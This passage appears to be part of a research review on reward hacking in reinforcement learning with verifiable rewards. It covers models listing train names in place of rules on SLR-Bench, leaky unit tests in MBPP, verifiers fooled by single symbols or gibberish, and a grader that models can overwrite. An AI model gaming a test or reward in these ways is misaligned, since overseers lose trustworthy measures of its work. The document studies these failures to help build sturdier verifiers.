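| It is train0 or train2 | passes | fails | shortcut |
| It has car0 or car2 | passes | fails | shortcut |
| It has a car carrying coal | fails | fails | wrong rule |

The red-car rule matches t1 and t3, the renamed eastbound trains. The two lists match neither, because the names in them no longer appear in the puzzle. New names also work better than shuffled old ones, because if the program reassigned the names train0 to train3 at random, a list would still pick out the two eastbound trains one time in six.

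The test catches only answers that depend on names. A model could still pass both checks by writing "it has a red car carrying coal, or a red car carrying grain", which describes the two eastbound trains one at a time. This answer would miss a new train with a red car carrying timber. A researcher could catch this by testing the answer on new trains labeled by the intended rule.

### Which models took the shortcut

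Helff and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting on 1,000 puzzles, split equally across four difficulty levels. They counted a puzzle as solved only if the answer passed both checks. The table shows some of the results. Its training labels for OpenAI's models are the researchers' assumptions. The GPT-5 models were OpenAI's leading family in 2025.

| Model | Labeled as RLVR-trained? | Hard puzzles solved | Shortcuts, 250 hard puzzles | Shortcuts, all 1,000 puzzles |
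|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | yes (assumed) | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | yes (assumed) | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | yes (assumed) | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | yes (assumed) | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | yes (assumed) | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | yes | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | yes | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | yes | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | no | 7% | 0 | 0 |
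| GPT-5 chat | no (assumed) | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | no (assumed) | 1% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 nano took the shortcut on 184 of the 250 hard puzzles, or about 74%. It took 368 of the 500 shortcuts in the experiment, so the totals mostly reflect one small model's behavior. Models rarely took shortcuts on easy puzzles, where they could usually find the rule.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain why some models give shortcuts more often than others. GPT-5 failed about 125 of the hard puzzles and gave a shortcut on one of them. GPT-5 nano failed about 242 and gave a shortcut on three quarters of those. GPT-4o failed nearly all the hard puzzles and never gave a shortcut.

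### Is RLVR the cause?

Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with RLVR take the shortcut. None of the models they label as trained without RLVR took it, but this comparison is weaker evidence than it seems.

OLMo-3 7B and 32B are RLVR-trained and never took the shortcut. The label on the Ministral models is also doubtful, because *Ministral 3* (2026), their developer's report, describes a GRPO stage on question-and-answer pairs in mathematics, code and visual reasoning that looks much like RLVR. Ministral also had few opportunities to take the shortcut. The 14B model wrote valid Prolog for only 50% of the puzzles and solved 47%, so it could have given a valid list instead of a rule on about 3%.

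The groups also differ in how much they reason. GPT-4o wrote about 300 tokens per puzzle, while GPT-5 mini wrote about 13,000 at high effort. At low effort, GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts, although its training was the same. Longer reasoning therefore seems to matter, but it isn't enough on its own, since OLMo-3 32B wrote about 16,000 tokens per puzzle without taking a shortcut.

Two versions of OLMo allow a closer comparison because, according to Helff and colleagues, OLMo-3.1 32B had the same training setup as OLMo-3 32B but more RLVR. The later model took 13 shortcuts and the earlier one took none. If both models were equally likely to take shortcuts, all 13 would come from the later model only about once in 8,000 times. Something about the longer training probably encouraged shortcuts, though they remained rare.

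The test also can't show why a model takes a shortcut. These models weren't being rewarded for their answers, and the prompt asked for a pattern. A model that lists the trains may be exploiting a weakness it expects in the grading, or it may have failed to find a rule and be giving the best partial answer it has.

The direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps. The settings were the same except for the verifier. One copy received its reward from the ordinary check of the labels, and the other from the check on the renamed puzzle. The researchers recorded both scores, each out of 10, throughout each run.

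With the ordinary verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept climbing while the stricter one leveled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. With the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout. The stricter verifier therefore prevented the name-based shortcut, though a small gap doesn't by itself show how many rules the model learned.

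This experiment supports a narrower claim than the comparison between models. Both copies were trained with RLVR, but only the one whose verifier accepted lists learned to list the trains, so the cause was RLVR combined with that verifier. The main weakness is that the paper describes only one run with each verifier. It also covers only one model and one kind of puzzle, and Helff and colleagues say that larger models may behave differently.

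### Leaky unit tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a similar comparison with a very different kind of flaw. MBPP is a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. These tests are *leaky*, meaning they accept some wrong programs. MBPP+ adds about 105 tests per exercise, which catch many of the mistakes the originals miss.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 exercises for 400 steps. In one condition the reward came from the original tests, and in the other from the additional tests. The conditions were otherwise identical, and each had five runs with different random seeds. Zhang then evaluated the models from both conditions on 292 held-out exercises, graded with additional tests of the same kind. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparison and the largest acceptable loss before collecting the data.

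The models trained on leaky tests earned 8.37 points more training reward but scored only 0.20 points lower on the held-out exercises. The 90% confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. A laxer test gives the same programs a higher score, so the extra reward doesn't show that the models learned to cheat.

Zhang's limit for an acceptable loss was 1.5 points. That is generous, because training improved the models by only about 2 points on the held-out exercises. A loss just under 1.5 points would have cancelled most of that gain. The measured result is more reassuring than the limit, but the true loss could still be about a third of the gain.

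Throughout training, about 15% of rewarded programs passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. Zhang could predict on which exercises this would happen. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each exercise, and Zhang measured the share of those passing the original tests that failed the additional ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests during training.

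On the exercises where the leaky tests most persistently rewarded wrong programs, the untrained model had usually made the same mistakes already. Zhang therefore concludes that the tests rewarded errors the model already made, and that it did not learn new ways to exploit the tests. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no increase in these errors, although for one model the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase.

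However, the model had little opportunity to learn each exercise's flaw. Zhang's counts imply about 6,400 rollouts per run, or 26 per exercise, so the model trained on each exercise only about three times in 400 steps. A mistake that one exercise's tests overlook is also unlikely to pass the next exercise's tests, whereas in SLR-Bench a list of trains works on every puzzle.

### Auditing the false positives

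The additional tests can also be wrong, so a program that passes the original tests and fails the additional ones may not be a false positive. In an early check of 24 such programs, eight verdicts depended on a fault in the tests. A second check of 20 programs classed as wrong overturned six of those verdicts. Zhang then examined all 2,821 cases from the five main runs instead of relying on samples.

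The audit used written rules for excusing a program, and Zhang added more as further faults in the tests came to light. The share of programs judged truly wrong fell from 68.84% (1,942 programs) under the first version of the rules to 59.91% (1,690) and then 47.57% (1,342). Training did not cause the fall, since the same programs were judged each time. Each new rule could only excuse programs, so the share could not rise.

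Four exercises show what the rules excused.

| Exercise | Fault in the additional tests |
|---|---|
| Find the longest run of capital letters | The reference solution has a bug, so 48 of 102 tests require a wrong answer. For "Aaa" the tests require 0 instead of 1. |
| Add up squares | The exercise requires a whole number, but three tests supply decimals. |
| Remove names that start with a lowercase letter | The reference solution also requires the second letter onward to be lowercase, which the exercise never mentions. |
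| Decide whether brackets are balanced | One test supplies an empty text, and the exercise doesn't define the answer. |

The audit also excused programs that were correct but too slow for the largest test inputs.

The final figure is more believable than the first because Zhang checked it against many specific faults. But rules that can only excuse programs protect against overcounting wrong programs, not undercounting them. The estimate is also imprecise (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%) because the cases are clustered by exercise. The shares for the two other models were 45.37% and 62.78%, and Zhang audited the second model less thoroughly.

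These faults also affect the main result, because Zhang compared one flawed verifier with another. The additional tests sometimes rejected correct programs, which may have held back the models trained on them. But the final evaluation used similar tests, which should have favored those models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that replacing the leaky tests with this larger set made little difference to small models in short runs, but weaker evidence about the effect of training with perfect tests.

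### Rule-based and model-based verifiers

A verifier for mathematics can apply fixed rules or ask a language model whether two answers are equivalent. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a large collection of mathematics problems, to compare a rule-based verifier with a hybrid. In the hybrid, a language model rechecked every answer the rules rejected.

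The hybrid recovered some correct answers that the rules missed. With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second verifier, average accuracy on six benchmarks reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone. Training took about 26% longer.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the second model to be a better judge. On answers that the rules had rejected, it recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But it was a worse source of reward. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply while correctness, as judged independently by GPT-4o, fell. The model being trained had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish, both of which the verifier accepted. Even the best version from that run scored only 55.6%.

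The rules had correctly rejected these replies, but the hybrid passed every rejection to the language model, whose weaknesses therefore determined the result. The ordinary model had similar weaknesses. When Huang and colleagues gave it wrong answers consisting of empty symbols, it accepted 23.6% of them, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned version. Yet no reward hacking appeared when they trained with it. They suggest that the model being trained wasn't strong enough to find those weaknesses. Chance could also explain this, since a small difference in what the model tries early on could decide whether it finds an exploit.

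Verifiers that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict were easy to fool. xVerify, which gives its verdict directly, resisted nearly all the attacks, and its reward stayed close to GPT-4o's judgment throughout training.

Later results support some of this. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check. It suggests that the choice of verifier matters less on DeepScaleR because many of its answers are plain numbers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that xVerify is much more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify but improved a trained model by only 0.8 points.

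The survey also describes an experiment in which researchers trained models against a language-model judge with ten random seeds. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty replies. Fine-tuning the judge on the replies that had fooled it prevented these collapses, but a new search still found replies that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Helff and colleagues did only one run with each verifier, and Huang and colleagues apparently did the same. If half of such runs can go wrong by chance, their results give only a rough idea of the risk.

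Countdown-Code, a test environment in which a model can overwrite the program that grades it, likewise led some models to cheat but not others.

### When a flaw does harm

These results differ so much because a flaw affects training only if the model finds it, and affects behavior most if exploiting it is easier than doing the task.

A model can find the flaw in very few attempts. Suppose it lists the trains in one response out of 1,000. With eight rollouts per puzzle and 64 puzzles per step, a list would appear about once every two steps, and GRPO could then reinforce it. If the rate were one in a million, a list would appear about once in 2,000 steps, so a run of 500 steps would probably end before the model found the flaw.

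Once a list appears, how strongly training reinforces it depends on the other rollouts' rewards. GPT-5 nano solved 3% of the hard puzzles. At that rate, if one of eight rollouts is a list and the other seven are honest attempts, all seven fail about 81% of the time. The list then gets an advantage of about +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. On the easiest puzzles, where the model solved 99%, all seven honest attempts succeed about 93% of the time. Every reward is then equal, and the list gains nothing. This could explain why shortcuts are concentrated on hard puzzles, although these are test results, not a record of GPT-5 nano's training.

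The leaky Python tests were different because some wrong programs passed them from the start, but exploiting the flaws brought the model little advantage. Writing a program with a bug that three tests miss is no easier than writing a correct one. If both kinds of program appear in the same group, they get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the bug. The main exception is a group in which every passing program is wrong. This happened in about 12% of groups with at least one passing program, but wrong programs still didn't become more common.

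Both conditions can change as models improve. A stronger model may find flaws that a weaker one never finds, but it also needs them less. In the tests by Helff and colleagues, raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of hard puzzles it solved from 8% to 44% and the number of shortcuts it took on them from 0 to 59. The larger GPT-5 solved 50% and took one shortcut. A developer therefore can't assume that a flaw is harmless because an earlier model didn't exploit it. Fuzzing before training can help find the most dangerous kind of flaw, which lets one simple reply pass on every problem.
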